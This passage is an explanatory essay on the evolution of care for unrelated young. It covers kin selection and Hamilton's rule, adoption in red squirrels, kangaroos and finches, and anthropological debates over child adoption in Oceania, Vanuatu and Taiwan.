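# Why Humans and Other Animals Care for Young That Are Not Their Kin

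## Kin selection and the puzzle of care for unrelated young

Many mammals and birds feed, carry or guard young that are not their own, and some do so for unrelated young. Biologists have long found this hard to explain, because raising young takes time and energy, and natural selection ought to favour animals that spend them on their own offspring or close relatives. Charles Darwin gave an early example in *The Descent of Man* (1871), citing the naturalist Brehm, who kept monkeys in captivity in North Africa. Brehm's monkeys, both males and females, always adopted orphans. One female baboon also adopted young monkeys of other species, and stole puppies and kittens, which she carried about.

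Her care did not extend to sharing food with the adopted young, which surprised Brehm, because his monkeys always divided food fairly with their own. Darwin also heard from a zookeeper about an old baboon that had adopted a rhesus monkey but dropped it as soon as a young drill and a young mandrill arrived in the cage. Darwin thought she perceived the newcomers as her "nearer relatives", meaning that their species were more similar to hers. But none of the three was her kin in the modern biological sense, and the kitten was not kin to Brehm's baboon. These are anecdotes about caged animals, mostly secondhand, and captivity may well make such adoptions more likely. Still, it is hard to see how adopting a kitten could help a baboon pass on her genes.

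### Babysitting, nursing and adoption

An *allomother* is any individual other than the mother, of either sex, that cares for an infant, and *allomaternal care* is the care it gives. (Many papers instead use the term *alloparental*, which excludes care by the father as well as the mother.) Allomothers range from a juvenile that holds a baby for ten minutes while the mother feeds to a female that carries an orphan for years.

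*Adoption*, at the far end of that range, is lasting, parent-like care of another's young by one main carer. In *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos*, King, Forsyth and colleagues (2015) define it as exclusive care of young of the same species that are not the carer's offspring, which would rule out the kittens. In *Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group*, Tokuyama, Toda and colleagues (2021) call adoption the most demanding kind of care for others' young, because it demands roughly as much of the adopter as caring for her own infant would. They counted a case as permanent only after the adopter had stayed close to the infant, carried it on long journeys and shared a nest with it for more than two months.

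Years of exclusive care for another female's infant are much harder to explain than small favours to a neighbour's infant, because the carer gives up far more. Bonobo mothers carry their infants until weaning, at about four or five years, and great ape mothers do not usually breed again before then. An adopter may therefore have one fewer infant of her own, whereas a babysitter loses only a little feeding time.

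*Allonursing* means giving milk to young that are not one's own. It can be part of an adoption, but not always. In a lion pride, for example, a cub can get milk from any lioness that has some, according to Evan Eisenberg's *The Adoption Paradox*. *Fostering* is a looser term. Eisenberg lists it with babysitting and crèches as something short of adoption, and among people it usually means care that is temporary or that leaves the birth parents with a claim on the child. When researchers move an infant to a new mother, they call it *cross-fostering*.

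The number of species that care for young that are not their own depends on which of these definitions is used. The figure usually given is 120 mammal species, and the source usually cited is Marianne Riedman's 1982 review of alloparental care and adoption in mammals and birds. King and colleagues cite the review for care of every kind, including nursing, guarding, carrying and grooming, while *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* (Razik, Brown and colleagues, 2021) cites it for adoption alone. A University of Maryland lecture slide lists 120 mammals with "some form of alloparental care", which fits the wider reading, but it names no source. The wider claim holds under either reading, because any species that adopts also, by definition, gives allomaternal care. The claim that 120 species adopt is much less secure. The figure also counts any species in which the behaviour had been reported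 even once by 1982, so it is weak evidence of how often the behaviour happens.

Adoption is rare in most species where researchers have counted it. King and colleagues found 11 adoptions among 326 young kangaroos, or 3 percent, and cite a rate of 0.2 percent for red squirrels. Eisenberg notes that 3 of 104 Alaskan brown bear litters included cubs from another mother. Without official figures, he estimates that 4 percent of people living in the United States around the turn of the millennium were adopted. The share is far higher on some Pacific islands.

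### Hamilton's rule

*Kin selection* is the process by which a gene that makes animals help others can spread through its benefits to relatives, even though the helpers themselves leave fewer offspring. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 how this can happen. Relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes, so if helpers mostly help relatives, much of the benefit goes to other bearers of the helping gene. Without this bias towards bearers, the gene would be expected to disappear, because animals that lack it would receive help without giving any.

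*Relatedness*, written r, is the chance, above the population average, that two individuals share a gene by descent from a common ancestor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the standard values: 0.5 for parent and child or for full siblings, 0.25 for grandparent and grandchild, and 0.125 for first cousins. For non-kin it is 0. Relatedness is measured against the population average because a gene for helping spreads only if the help reaches carriers of the gene more often than it would by chance. Two chimpanzees are therefore not kin just because they share nearly all their DNA.

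Hamilton's rule puts this in one line. Selection favours costly help when

rB > C

where B is the recipient's gain and C the helper's loss, both in reproductive success, which for simplicity can be the expected number of offspring.

Suppose that an orphan with a carer can expect 0.8 more offspring over its lifetime than an orphan without one (B), and that the carer can expect 0.15 fewer (C). If the orphan is the carer's grandchild, r = 0.25 and rB = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which is more than 0.15, so selection favours the care. If the orphan is a first cousin, rB is only 0.1, and selection works against it. The break-even relatedness is C/B, or about 0.19. For an unrelated orphan, rB is zero however large B is, so by this arithmetic even saving the infant's life does nothing to spread the carer's genes.

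What can change the result at r = 0 is some other gain to the carer. Call this *direct benefit* D: practice at mothering, say, or a future ally. The condition becomes rB + D > C, and for a stranger's infant that reduces to D > C. A carer who gained 0.2 offspring from the practice and lost 0.15 through the effort would come out 0.05 ahead, and selection would favour her care for a complete stranger. (There is a theoretical exception. A helping gene could spread without kinship if something else, such as a shared taste for one feeding ground, brought its bearers together. In practice kinship is the main thing that does so.)

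Hamilton also described the same process from the animal's point of view. An animal's *inclusive fitness* is its own reproductive success plus its effects on the success of others, each weighted by r. The carer of the orphaned grandchild loses 0.15 in personal fitness and gains 0.2 through the grandchild, so her inclusive fitness rises by 0.05.

Testing the rule in the wild is a lot of work because it requires measuring r, B and C in the same population. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, measured all three in a small songbird near Sheffield, England. Most nests in that population fail, usually because of predators, and some of the failed parents then feed chicks at another nest. The average relatedness of helper to brood was only 0.16. Each helper added about 0.29 sons that survived to breed locally, a benefit of 0.047 when weighted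 by r. A small gain from the better survival of the chicks' father brings the total to 0.048. The cost to the helper, from its own lower survival, was 0.029, so the benefits exceeded the costs by about two thirds.

The cost is the least certain of these numbers. Helpers survived better than failed breeders that could have helped relatives but did not. Hatchwell and colleagues inferred a cost by arguing that these non-helpers were already in poor condition, and by comparing the helpers' survival with an estimate for healthy birds that did not help. If that argument overstates the cost, the rule is easier to satisfy, but the helpers may not have been making a sacrifice at all.

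The more important finding for care of unrelated young is that a substantial proportion of the helpers fed chicks that were not their kin, with no benefit to themselves that Hatchwell and colleagues could detect. Hamilton's rule held on average, but not for those birds. So a case of care for non-kin does not by itself refute kin selection. Selection can maintain helping that raises inclusive fitness on average, even if some of the help brings no benefit. The question is then why the animals do not discriminate more sharply. Kin selection does not require them to recognise kin, because an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help relatives if its relatives live nearby. Cuckoos exploit this indiscriminate care when they lay their eggs in other birds' nests.

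Hatchwell and colleagues cite a review that found only 12 studies, across all kinds of organisms, with the data to test Hamilton's rule explicitly in natural populations. Only three of them involved vertebrates, and some biologists have questioned kin selection theory partly because such tests are so few. The expectation that costly care should go to kin has broader support, since helpers in many bird species prefer relatives and Japanese macaques mostly defend close kin, but these patterns are weaker evidence than measurements of r, B and C.

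### Why care evolved and what moves the carer now

Animals do not calculate how caring for young will affect the spread of their genes. Why selection preserved a trait is a separate question from what motivates the animal now. People like fatty food because the taste helped their ancestors survive, but they don't eat it in order to have more descendants. William FitzPatrick uses this comparison in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* (2025), and argues that real concern for others can evolve like any other trait, provided that it tends to spread the genes behind it. If early humans rarely met outsiders, a general concern for whoever was around might have required fewer resources than a concern that depended on identifying kin first. FitzPatrick admits that this is largely speculative, because a model of how concern could have evolved does not establish that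 it evolved that way.

Eisenberg, who adopted a daughter from China, writes that seeing or thinking about her makes him deeply happy, and that no form of Darwinism would have predicted this. He is partly right, because Darwinian theory has difficulty explaining why he loves an unrelated child (r = 0), but it can explain why his love is sincere. Human children need many years of care, and a parent who is really attached to a child is probably more reliable over those years than one who is calculating, so selection for good parents could easily produce real attachment. Razik and colleagues similarly argue that adoption in general can be rewarding to the adopter even if it doesn't help her reproduce.

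A sincere wish to care is compatible with any evolutionary explanation of that care. A young female who gains practice from holding infants may simply want to hold them. Biologists call care *misdirected* when a response that evolved for one's own young goes to another's. In some species, carers do mistake another's infant for their own, but human adopters know that the child was born to someone else.

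The word "altruism" causes a lot of confusion here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* attributes part of the old dispute over whether altruism exists to the word's many meanings. Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another's, whatever the intention, so even a sterile worker ant qualifies. In ordinary speech, altruism is a motive, the wish to help someone for that person's own sake.

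Altruistic motives and biological altruism can each occur without the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism, a mother bear who risks her life for her cubs need not be acting for their sake. She is also not clearly an altruist in the biological sense, because the cubs are her own offspring and defending them probably raises her reproductive success. A farming couple who take in an orphan out of pure kindness, and later benefit from the extra labor, are altruists by motive but may have no fewer descendants as a result. Evidence that adopters benefit therefore does not show that they are selfish, nor does their love for the child show that adoption reduces their reproductive success.

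### Four explanations

*Infant adoptions in wild bonnet macaques (Macaca radiata)* lists eight possible reasons why animals care for others' young, including reciprocal altruism, practice at mothering and plain attraction to infants. Most such proposals fit under four broader explanations. More than one may apply to a single adoption, but they lead to different predictions.

- Care follows kinship, or the signs that usually go with kinship, such as growing up in the same place. If so, orphans should go to relatives when relatives are available, and carers should invest less as relatedness falls.

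- Care for strangers' young is misdirected parental care. In that case it should be commonest where mix-ups are easy or the urge to care is already strong, as in crowded breeding grounds or among females with milk, and the carers should get nothing out of it.

- Care pays the carer, through practice, allies, mates or a larger group. Then animals that care for unrelated young should do better afterwards than similar animals that do not, and those with the most to gain should be the keenest.

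- Shared child-rearing broadened care in humans, because human ancestors came to depend on help from many people to raise a child. This predicts a difference between species, with a readier response to other people's infants in humans than in the other great apes, whose mothers in the wild, according to Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents*, refuse to let others hold or carry their babies.

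## The case that care follows kinship, and the argument over adoption in Oceania

Adoption is much less puzzling if most adopters are related to the young they take in. Many mammals that adopt live in family groups, where the females nearest to an orphan are likely to be its aunts, grandmothers or older sisters, and Hamilton's rule can then explain why they adopt. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, put the number of mammal species with reports of full adoption at 62 or more, about half the usual figure of 120. Most cases come from species that breed cooperatively or live in groups of kin.

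Animals cannot see genes, so the kinship view has to explain adoption by non-relatives as a response to signs that usually go with kinship. This makes the view hard to test, because its defenders can attribute adoption by kin to kin selection and adoption by strangers to a misread sign. A testable version would predict that carers rarely pass over a needy relative for a stranger when caring for either would be equally demanding, and that they rarely give lasting care to infants that show none of the signs.

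### Orphaned red squirrels

Social animals are a poor test of whether care follows kinship, because a female who adopts may gain an ally or a larger group, and the only young available to her may be her relatives'. Gorrell and colleagues avoided both problems by studying North American red squirrels in the Yukon, which live alone and defend their territories all year. Apart from mating and family contacts, only 307 of the 54,785 squirrel behaviours the team recorded were physical interactions between adults, and all were aggressive chases.

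Between 1989 and 2008 the team followed 2,230 litters and found five adoptions, or 0.2 percent. In each case a nursing female suckled another female's pup until weaning. Four of the pups were about old enough to leave the nest when the researchers noticed them. They found the fifth when they opened a nest and saw one pup of 20.6 grams among littermates that averaged 13.7 grams. Its ear notch and DNA matched those of a pup from a neighbouring litter. At six days old it could not have made the journey alone, so the adopter had probably carried it to her nest.

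All five adopters were kin to the orphan, with a relatedness of at least 0.125. To test whether this could be chance, the team counted the nursing females that lived within 75 metres and had given birth within 19 days of the orphan's mother. Each orphan had between two and four such neighbours, only one of which was kin. If the orphans had gone to neighbours at random, the chance of all five ending up with kin would have been 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 1 percent. The team also found 29 litters that lost their mother near a nursing female but were not adopted. In 27 of these cases, none of the available females was kin.

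Gorrell and colleagues used the survival records to apply Hamilton's rule. A pup's chance of living until the next spring falls by roughly 3.5 percentage points with each extra pup in the litter. The benefit b is the orphan's chance of survival in its new litter. The cost c is the survival that the adopter's own pups lose, multiplied by 0.5, her relatedness to them. For the adopter that already had four pups, DNA put her relatedness to the orphan, r, at 0.368. A pup in a litter of five has a survival chance of about 0.212, so rb = 0.368 × 0.212 = 0.078. Her own four pups each lost 0.035, so c = 0.5 × 4 × 0.035 = 0.070. The adoption satisfied Hamilton's rule because rb exceeded c by 0.008.

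| Related neighbour | Her own pups | r | rb − c | Did she adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.125 | 0.044 | Yes |
| Second | 0 | 0.25 | 0.088 | Yes |
| Third and fourth | 2 | 0.125 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| Fifth | 4 | 0.368 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Sixth and seventh | 3 | 0.125 | −0.022 | No |

All the signs are as the rule predicts, but the margins are small. The third and fourth adopters gained almost nothing. The fifth adoption satisfies the rule only if relatedness is estimated from DNA, and that estimate has a standard error of 0.158. With the 0.25 that her family tree guarantees, she would have lost about 0.017. The first two had just lost their own litters, so adoption had no cost for them, and by this calculation they would have lost nothing by adopting a stranger's pup either. They would also have gained more from two orphans than from one, and more were probably available, but each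 took only one. The study is good evidence that red squirrels adopt kin and leave strangers to die, but much weaker evidence that their choices follow the finer calculation of costs and benefits.

Nobody knows how the adopters picked out their relatives. When researchers moved pups between nests in earlier experiments, the foster pups grew as fast as the mother's own, so females do not seem to detect a stranger once it is in the nest. Gorrell and colleagues suspect that a female recognizes the orphan's mother as a relative before the mother dies. She might do so by her calls, but Shonfield et al. (2017) found that squirrels did not respond differently to the unsolicited territorial rattles of kin and non-kin. They suggest that discrimination depends on context.

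### Recognising kin without seeing genes

Animals can identify likely kin by resemblance, location and early company. Some rodents treat relatives better than non-relatives even if they grew up apart, which they can only do by smell or looks. Location and early company are useful signs because animals that share a nest are probably siblings. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* reviews this work and notes that many animals combine physical and spatial signs. In ordinary life these signs usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. For example, when an orphaned chimpanzee goes to an older sibling, that sibling is both kin and a familiar companion.

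Such signs only have to be accurate on average, as with the long-tailed tits that sometimes fed unrelated chicks. If nine in ten of a child's housemates are full siblings and the tenth is unrelated, the child's average relatedness to them is 0.45. A habit of helping them all equally, including the unrelated one, can then spread if the helper loses less than 0.45 of what the recipient gains.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, looked for the signs that people use to detect their siblings. They reasoned that an older child's best evidence is seeing its own mother care for a newborn, because maternity is about as certain as kinship gets. A younger child cannot have seen this, so they proposed that it relies on how many years the two children live together while their parents look after them. In their model, the mind combines the two signs into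 one estimate of relatedness, which governs both generosity towards the sibling and aversion to incest.

For the generosity test, 154 people aged 16 to 21 reported on 287 siblings, giving the number of favours they had done each one in the past month and rating their willingness to donate a kidney to that sibling. Altruism correlated with years lived together at 0.41 among the 185 pairs in which the participant had not seen the mother with the newborn. In the other 102 pairs, the correlation was close to zero, and altruism was high however long they had lived together. The regression lines suggest that it takes 14 to 18 years of living together to produce as much altruism as seeing the mother with the baby.

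The tests of incest aversion, which brought the total to over 600 participants, showed much the same pattern. They are the best part of the evidence because a warm or stable family might well make a child generous to siblings for reasons unrelated to kin detection, but it would not explain why disgust at incest follows the same two signs. The number of years siblings had spent together also did not predict how generous people thought they were in general.

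In 22 of the pairs, the older sibling was a step-sibling or adopted, and the participant knew it. Altruism still rose with years together (a correlation of 0.38). Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the detection system overrides belief when the two conflict. That fits their results on incest better than those on helping. Among younger siblings in general, years together predicted altruism only weakly when belief about kinship was held constant (0.12), while belief predicted it more strongly when years together were held constant (0.29). So people seem to help a sibling partly because they think of that person as a sibling, which matters for adoption because everyone usually knows who is related to whom.

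The study is also correlational and concerns siblings, so it cannot show what makes an adult care for a child. But other evidence also suggests that shared upbringing has a strong effect even without shared genes. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* reports that living together influences sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does. Lieberman and colleagues also cite older research on unrelated children who grew up together, in communal nurseries or as future spouses. These children married each other less often, or had fewer children and more divorces if they did marry, as if they had come to regard each other as siblings. So when a couple take in an unrelated baby, their older children see their mother caring for a newborn, which is the strongest known sign of kinship.

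### Sahlins against kin selection, and Silk's reply

Pacific Islanders move children between households so often that anthropologists could use the practice to test these ideas. *Demythologizing Adoption* (Rauchholz, 2008) reports that in Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, between 10 and 90 percent of an island's population may be adopted. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in 1976 that such societies disprove kin selection theory, because many of their children do not grow up with their closest genetic relatives.

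Sahlins's deeper objection was that kinship is cultural. Many societies trace descent through only one parent, so equally close genetic relatives can belong to different groups. A man is as closely related to his brother's son as to his sister's son (r = 0.25). Where descent runs through men, the brother's son belongs to his clan, but the sister's son is an outsider, perhaps even an enemy. Sahlins thought that if people decide whom to help by clan membership, r explains nothing about their behaviour.

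Joan Silk, an anthropologist who also studies primates, replied in 1980 with a survey of adoption in Oceania. She pointed out that kin selection predicts a preference for relatives, and perhaps some favouritism towards one's own children, which is compatible with raising someone else's. Adoption rates in her survey were high. In Maat, on the island of Efate, 31 percent of people had been through an adoption, as had 13 percent on Rotuma. But in most of the societies the adopters were close relatives of the children.

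Silk found two other patterns that fit the theory. Children tended to move from large families to couples with few children or none, and adopted children were at a disadvantage in inheriting land. The first pattern fits because a childless aunt who takes one of her sister's seven children has no children of her own to deprive. This lowers the cost term in Hamilton's rule, so even a relatedness of 0.25 can be enough to favor adoption. The two squirrels that had lost their litters also had no young of their own to deprive.

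Studies of single societies show how much the reasons for adoption vary, even where the adopters are kin:

- On Romónum in Chuuk Lagoon, Ruth Goodenough found that infertility was a main motive.
- On Namoluk, an atoll in the same state, people adopted more often even though they were more fertile, and described it as a way of sharing among relatives, much as they shared land and food.
- On Pulap, adoption strengthened ties between brothers and sisters of the same maternal line.
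- On Pingelap, Damas (1983), in *Demography and Kinship as Variables of Adoption in the Carolines*, found that adoption clearly rose and fell with childlessness.
- On Vao, in Vanuatu, men usually adopted the children of a "classificatory" brother from their own local group, a category that covers cousins and more distant men as well as true brothers.

The last case does not fully support either side. The adopter is probably a blood relative, as Silk would expect, but he is eligible because he belongs to a category that is not a measure of relatedness.

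### Kinship made by feeding

David Schneider, an anthropologist who had worked on the Micronesian island of Yap, took the cultural argument further in 1984. He wrote that if blood ties were as powerful as most scholars assumed, adoption ought to be impossible or at least rare. Mac Marshall replies in *Preface* (2008), his introduction to a collection of papers on Pacific adoption, that Schneider may have overlooked the crucial fact that the overwhelming majority of these adoptions are between blood relatives. Marshall also credits Schneider with transforming the study of kinship, so his objection is not partisan.

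Marshall himself questions how adoptions are counted. All of the papers in the collection mention grandparents who "adopt" a grandchild, often the baby of an unmarried daughter who lives next door or in the same house. He asks whether this is adoption or just what grandparents do. If it isn't adoption, the share of Pacific adopters who are close kin must be lower than it looks.

Marshall accepts much of the cultural account of what kinship means to the people concerned. In nearly every Pacific society that ethnographers have described, food, rather than blood, makes people kin. The Hawaiian word for adoption, *hanai*, means to nurture or feed, and the Tahitian *fa'a'amu* also refers to feeding a child. Among the Mewun of Vanuatu, adults who feed a child earn a share in that child, and on Vanua Lava children become relatives by eating from one basket. In later work, Sahlins similarly defined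 kinship as a "mutuality of being", in which relatives are part of one another's lives and identities, whether through birth or through what they do for each other.

A biologist can accept all of this, because it describes what people count as kinship, while Silk's claim is about who raises whose child. The two accounts may share a mechanism, since children who eat from one basket for fifteen years also grow up together, and Lieberman and colleagues found that living together in childhood matters among siblings.

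A stronger version of the cultural view, that in the Pacific the ties people make outweigh those of birth, has not held up well. Rauchholz, who spent much of his childhood in Chuuk, collected about 200 cases of adoption there and found that around 90 percent of the adopted people reported feelings of rejection or of not belonging. A woman he calls Hilary grew up with her mother's childless brother and his wife. The wife later adopted two children from her own maternal line and, by Hilary's account, showed them more affection. A man who had given land to his adopted daughter advised her to sell it before he died, because he expected his siblings to take it back. Members of his lineage later admitted that they would have.

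Earlier ethnographers may have overlooked such feelings because Chuukese people consider it disloyal to voice them. But Rauchholz found his cases through friends and relatives, and only thirty of the adopted people gave him in-depth accounts, so the 90 percent figure is rough. These people missed their parents, but most had grown up with close kin, so low relatedness cannot explain the pain of adoption.

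### Child transfers in Vanuatu and Taiwan

More recent fieldwork confirms Silk's finding that children usually go to relatives, but undermines the link with large families. In 2019 researchers recorded the living arrangements of 282 children aged 3 to 11 in villages on the islands of Efate and Espiritu Santo, in Vanuatu. Forty-eight of them, or 17 percent, lived with neither biological parent, and 42 of the 48 lived with relatives, mostly grandparents, aunts and uncles. These 48 children had 1.7 siblings on average, compared with 2.6 for children who lived with both parents, and they lived with about as many children in their new homes as they had siblings. Their parents had usually separated or left to find work, often on farms in Australia and New Zealand. Birth rates have fallen since the period that Silk's sources describe, which may be why family size no longer matters.

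Of the 48 children, nine were formally adopted and 39 were informally fostered. Three of the adopted children lived with unrelated carers, but only one of the fostered children did. Kin selection would lead us to expect the reverse, since the most permanent and demanding care should be the most restricted to kin. Nine adoptions are too few to support a conclusion, but the same comparison should be made with a larger sample.

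The carers seemed to invest less in these children. Of those living with neither parent, 40 percent rarely or never took part in a reading scheme that required an adult's help at home, compared with 15 percent of children living with both parents. But the reason for the move appears to matter a great deal. Most children whose parents had sent them away for work or schooling took part often or always, while most of those removed from a crisis at home rarely or never did. The researchers had too few cases to compare foster children with the carers' own children in the same house, which would have been a much better test of favouritism.

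Another problem with reading the 42 out of 48 as evidence of kin preference is that these villages consist of interlinked extended families, so a child who moved to a random household might well end up with a relative. Gorrell and colleagues could rule out this explanation for squirrels because they had counted the unrelated neighbours. Without a similar count for the villages, the figure shows that kin do most of the caring, but not how strongly people prefer kin to others.

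Which side of the family takes the children also varies. In the Vanuatu villages, about 84 percent of the children who lived with extended family but neither parent were with their mother's side. Among the Kwaio of the Solomon Islands, foster children usually go to the father's relatives, who have a say because they helped to pay for his marriage. Relatedness is nominally the same on both sides. Doubt about paternity could explain a preference for the mother's family, but it cannot explain the Kwaio practice. Sahlins was right at least that rules of descent and marriage payment decide which of several equally related people will raise a child.

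Such rules can also make people more generous to kin than Hamilton's rule would predict. Jones (2016), in *Socially Enforced Nepotism*, illustrates this with three brothers, one of whom needs help. A brother acting alone should help only if 0.5b > c. Now suppose that a gene makes each of the other two give extra help on condition that the other does the same. The condition becomes

r_C b > c, where r_C = (1 + 6p)/(2 + 8p)

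and p is the frequency of the gene. As the gene goes from very rare to universal, r_C rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Help that costs 0.6 of its benefit would never pay a brother acting alone, but here it pays once more than a sixth of the gene copies in the population are of the conditional type. The intuition is that both helpers gain when their brother does well, so each has a reason to hold the other to the bargain.

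Jones extends the idea to larger groups, in which people who are generous to shared relatives earn a good reputation and get help in return. If group members are modestly related, competition between groups can favour norms that oblige the strong to help even those who can never repay them. This would explain why a distant clansman can ask for hospitality and expect to get it. Jones does not test the model on adoption, but it shows that social pressure and kin selection, which Sahlins had treated as rival explanations, can work together.

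Historical Taiwan is harder for the kinship view to explain. Families there often adopted unrelated girls, some of them as future wives for their sons. Mattison, Seabright and colleagues (2018), in *Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan*, reasoned that the future wives should have received better care because they would bear the family's grandchildren. But both groups of adopted girls died at lower rates than biological daughters, and the advantage was larger for the girls who were not meant to marry a son. *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls* also found no harm from adoption. Adopted girls may have fared better because parents who strongly favoured sons neglected the daughters they kept.

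Silk herself concluded in 1990 that adoption in Western societies, where many adopters have no family tie to the child, does not fit the pattern of kin altruism she had found in the Pacific. She contrasted people, who are reluctant to give up their own children, with cuckoos, which leave their young for others to raise. She also noted that people will knowingly raise a stranger's child, while robins throw out the young of parasitic cowbirds.

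## The case that care for strangers' young is misdirected parental care

American robins usually throw cowbird eggs out of their nests, but many other birds accept a parasite's egg and then feed the chick until it can fly, though it belongs to another species and they gain nothing by raising it. The usual explanation is that parents have evolved a strong response to begging, because a parent that ignores its own chicks leaves no descendants. A response strong enough to make a bird feed all of its own chicks will also make it feed some that belong to others. If that is right, care for strangers' young is a side effect of good parenting and need not benefit the carer. It persists as long as it reduces parents' reproductive success less than a more selective response would.

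### From Williams to the dispute over helpers

The biologist George Williams applied this idea in 1966 to birds that feed chicks at other birds' nests. He thought that selection maintains parental behaviour, but that "a less than perfect system of timing mechanism" controls it (quoted in Price, Millington and Grant, *Helping at the Nest in Darwin's Finches as Misdirected Parental Care*). A bird may be ready to feed chicks before it has any, or still be ready after losing them.

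Price and colleagues tested the idea on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. A drought in 1977 had killed more females than males, and by January 1979 about 77 percent of the adult cactus finches were male. The team watched 11 nests for a full day each. At every nest, at least one unpaired male came to feed the nestlings, making about five visits a day, compared with the father's 24.

The team treated misdirected care as the null hypothesis, to be kept unless the evidence favoured another explanation, and considered the alternatives. The helpers were probably not relatives. Sons copy their father's song, but one helper sang the rarer of the island's two songs and fed chicks at three nests where the father sang the common one. At least five helpers had already bred, so they did not need practice at raising chicks. None is known to have later paired with a female it had fed or with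 the mother of a brood it had helped. The helpers' care also stopped almost entirely once chicks left the nest, when only one of more than 1,000 feedings was by a male other than the father.

This is a careful process of elimination, but it is based on only 11 helpers. By March 1980 ten of them had found mates, compared with 20 of the 29 unmated males not known to have helped. Helpers therefore found mates more often, and although the difference is not statistically significant, a sample this small could easily miss a real benefit.

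In 1987 Ian Jamieson and John Craig extended the argument to all cooperatively breeding birds. They held that helpers feed chicks automatically, in response to a gaping, noisy mouth. In their 1989 reply, *On the Significance of Helping Behavior in Birds*, Ligon and Stacey list the evidence in favour: birds too young to breed respond this way, many birds have fed chicks of other species, and one wild bird fed fish. Helpers are often young birds that have stayed on their parents' territory, where they can hardly avoid begging chicks. Jamieson and Craig concluded that selection had not favoured helping as such, and that biologists should stop trying to explain it by its benefits.

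Ligon and Stacey accepted much of this as an account of how helping began. They agreed that in some species, such as Harris's hawk and the pygmy nuthatch, helpers make no detectable difference to the number of young. But they thought Jamieson and Craig had confused the origin of a behaviour with its present use. Acorn woodpeckers that join a group after egg-laying, and so cannot be the parents, refuse to feed the chicks and sometimes kill them. If feeding were a fixed response to begging, these birds would feed the chicks too, so selection can evidently suppress the response. In Arabian babblers and green woodhoopoes, helpers steal food from each other to deliver it themselves, which would be strange if they had nothing to gain.

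Koenig and Mumme made the same distinction between the origin of helping and its current function. They considered it plausible that helping arose as a by-product of selection on parents to feed begging young. In at least ten species, parents with helpers bring less food themselves, but this affects selection only if the parents then live longer or raise more young.

Koenig and Dickinson (2004), in *Ecology and Evolution of Cooperative Breeding in Birds*, report that critics had "hammered" the by-product view as an explanation of what helping does today, but that it had come back stronger than ever as an explanation of how helping began. In the same book, David Ligon and Brent Burt trace helping across the bird family tree. If helping began as a response to begging, it should have evolved mostly in lineages whose chicks hatch helpless and depend on being fed. One reconstruction put 20 of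 28 origins in such lineages, and another put 30 of 38 there. Only the second result clearly exceeded what chance would produce (P = 0.01, against 0.10 for the first).

A behaviour can start as an accident and become useful later. Koenig and Dickinson note that in several bird species selection has since modified physiology in ways that make helping easier, which would not have happened if helping were purely a mistake.

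### When accepting a stranger is the better bet

The claim that mistakes can be worth making has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that an infant approaches a female and that p is the chance that it is hers. Rejecting her own infant would cost her B, and accepting a stranger would cost her C, both in lost reproductive success. (These are not the B and C of Hamilton's rule.) If she rejects all such infants, she loses pB on average. If she accepts them all, she loses (1 − p)C. Accepting is better when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

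p > C/(B + C)

Suppose a mother loses B = 10 if she rejects her own infant and C = 2 if she accepts a stranger's. She should accept an infant whenever p, the probability that it is hers, exceeds 2/12, or one in six. At p = 0.2, four out of five such infants are strangers', but she would lose an average of 2 per infant by rejecting them all and only 1.6 by accepting them all.

Crowding lowers p, the chance that an approaching infant is her own, because more of the infants that approach belong to someone else. Suppose that strangers are 1 percent of them in a sparse population and 30 percent in a dense one. Then p is 0.99 in the first and 0.7 in the second. Both are far above one in six, so she should accept in either case, but she will make thirty times as many mistakes per approach in the dense population. If crowding pushed p below one in six, she should start to refuse any infant she could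 not identify. Selection for better recognition also grows stronger as mistakes become more frequent. Pierotti (1991), in *Infanticide versus Adoption*, reports that birds of more colonial species recognise their own offspring better, and that adoption seems to be more common in less colonial species. Within a species, adoption should therefore be more common in crowded years, but it will not necessarily be more common in species that live more densely.

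Checking takes time, and delay can be dangerous. A perfect check that carries a loss of k is worth making only if k is less than (1 − p)C, the average loss from accepting blindly. With p = 0.9 and C = 2, that average is 0.2, so even a slightly dangerous delay would do more harm than good. For the same reason, parents may never evolve the ability to recognize their own young where mix-ups are rare. A mother rat, whose newborn pups stay in a nest, will usually accept other pups, whereas a ewe, whose lamb mixes with the flock, soon refuses any lamb but her own.

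When care takes less effort, C falls and so does the threshold. If C falls from 2 to 0.5, she should accept at any p above 1 in 21. Swans, geese and ducks guard their young but do not feed them, so an extra one takes little more effort. Pierotti found that adoption is common in birds of this kind and that nobody had reported adults killing strange young. But an extra gosling may also benefit the parents by making it less likely that a predator takes one of their own.

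Under this rule, a carer who knows that an infant is not hers should refuse to care for it, however little effort the care takes, because p, the probability that it is hers, is zero. Mistaken identity therefore cannot explain why some carers knowingly adopt the young of others. To explain these adoptions, the misdirection view must also claim that infants trigger the wish to care whatever the carer knows about their parentage. People similarly enjoy artificial sweeteners although they know that there is no sugar in them.

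### Kangaroos in the wrong pouch

Eastern grey kangaroos fit the mistaken-identity version well. A female usually has one young at a time. The young first leaves the pouch at about six and a half months, leaves for good at about ten and a half, and suckles until at least 18 months. King and colleagues followed a dense population at Wilsons Promontory, in southern Australia, from 2008 to 2013. They found 11 adoptions among 326 young, eight by seeing a marked young with the wrong female and three from DNA. The young changed mothers between 7 and 11 months of age, when they were climbing in and out of the pouch, and those that survived to leave it suckled from the new mother for another six months on average.

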